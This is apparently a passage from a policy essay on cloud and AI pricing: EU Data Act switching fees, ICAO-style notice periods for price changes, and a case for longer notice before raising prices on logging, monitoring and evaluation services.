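Customers who can leave easily have less need for rules on equal terms. Cloud companies have traditionally charged for moving data out of their systems, which makes leaving more expensive. The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023, is phasing these charges out. Since January 2024, providers may charge a departing customer no more than the direct cost of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. Google, Amazon and Microsoft announced in 2024 that they would waive transfer fees for customers who were leaving.

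The fees matter mostly to customers with a lot of data. At ten cents per gigabyte, a customer who logs a billion tokens of text a month would pay $2.40 to move six months of logs, while moving five petabytes of training data would cost $500,000.

Customers who use two clouds at once get less protection, because a provider may still charge them for transfers after January 2027, though only at cost. This affects anyone who runs a model on one cloud and sends the logs to an independent monitor on another. Customers who use the provider's own monitor avoid the fee, so a high fee would favour that monitor. The fee is a few dollars for text logs, but for video or screenshots it could influence which monitor a customer chooses.

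The Act still allows penalties for ending a contract early, but the provider must disclose them before the customer signs. A customer who leaves halfway through a $1 million commitment could owe far more than any transfer fee. Credits that work on only one cloud also discourage customers from leaving. A bank that moves its monitor to a different model must test whether the new one still catches the same attacks, and no law can remove that cost.

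### Notice and consultation

A price that is the same for everyone can still catch some customers unprepared. ICAO recommends that providers normally give users at least four months' notice of a proposed change in charges, along with the financial information they need to comment on it. Providers should also explain their final decision and give at least one month's notice of it, which can overlap with the four months. If they can't reach agreement with users, they may still impose the charge, but users can appeal to an independent body where one exists. ICAO also wants increases to be gradual where possible.

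Recent changes in AI and messaging prices gave customers anything from a week to three months.

| Price change | First notice | Notice of the exact price |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's recommendation | At least four months | At least one month |
| Meta charging businesses for WhatsApp replies, from 1 October 2026 | Three months | One month |
| Google doubling the price of Gemini 4 Argon, on 1 December 2026 | Over five weeks | Over five weeks |
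| Google doubling the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, on 1 December 2026 | Three weeks | Three weeks |
| Meta charging AI assistants in most of the EU, from 11 March 2026 | One week | One week |

Meta gave ordinary businesses close to the notice that ICAO's standard calls for, but it gave AI assistants only a week, so both the notice and the price were unequal. As Willison noted, Google told customers about the Argon increase when it launched the model. Anyone who read the price list would have known that the introductory price was temporary, which makes the short notice more defensible.

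Three weeks' notice is still short for a safety test. With the same mix of cached input, fresh input and output as before, the evaluator who needs 31.2 billion tokens over 28 days would have paid $14,040 at Carbon's introductory price. If the test had started on 10 November, the day Google announced the increase, the last week would have been charged at the higher price and the total would have been $17,550. A test started in December would have cost $28,080.

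Notice also has to reach the people affected by a change. Willison learned only from a failed automated job that GitHub had retired its service for running AI models. A monitor that depends on such a service could also stop working, so a provider should give at least as much notice before withdrawing a service as before raising its price. It could send the notice to each account that uses the service instead of relying on a blog post.

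Applying ICAO's four-month notice period to every AI price would have drawbacks. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a proposed increase might take effect only after a newer model had replaced the one it applied to. A provider could also avoid the rule by launching a slightly different model at a higher price.

Computing costs can rise quickly as well. B200 rents rose by an average of about 9% a month between January and October. A provider that rented its chips at market rates and had to wait four months to raise its prices would have absorbed a 42% increase in rent first. Providers facing this risk would probably charge more from the start and offer fewer introductory discounts. Long public notice also gives rivals time to match an increase before it takes effect, which weakens competition.

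Price cuts need no notice, since delaying them only hurts customers. For ordinary use, a month's notice of an increase seems a reasonable compromise. The full four months' notice is justified for logs, monitoring and evaluator access, because customers build systems and budgets around these services, and the services make up a small part of a provider's revenue. A provider could also let any test already under way finish at the old price, which would have saved the evaluator in the example $3,510.

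Some changes can't wait four months. If attackers are exploiting a free service, the provider may need to start charging or limit its use immediately. It could make the change temporarily, explain why and consult afterwards. When the provider publishes its decision on a planned change to safety services, it should include its answers to objections from the evaluators and monitoring customers it consulted.
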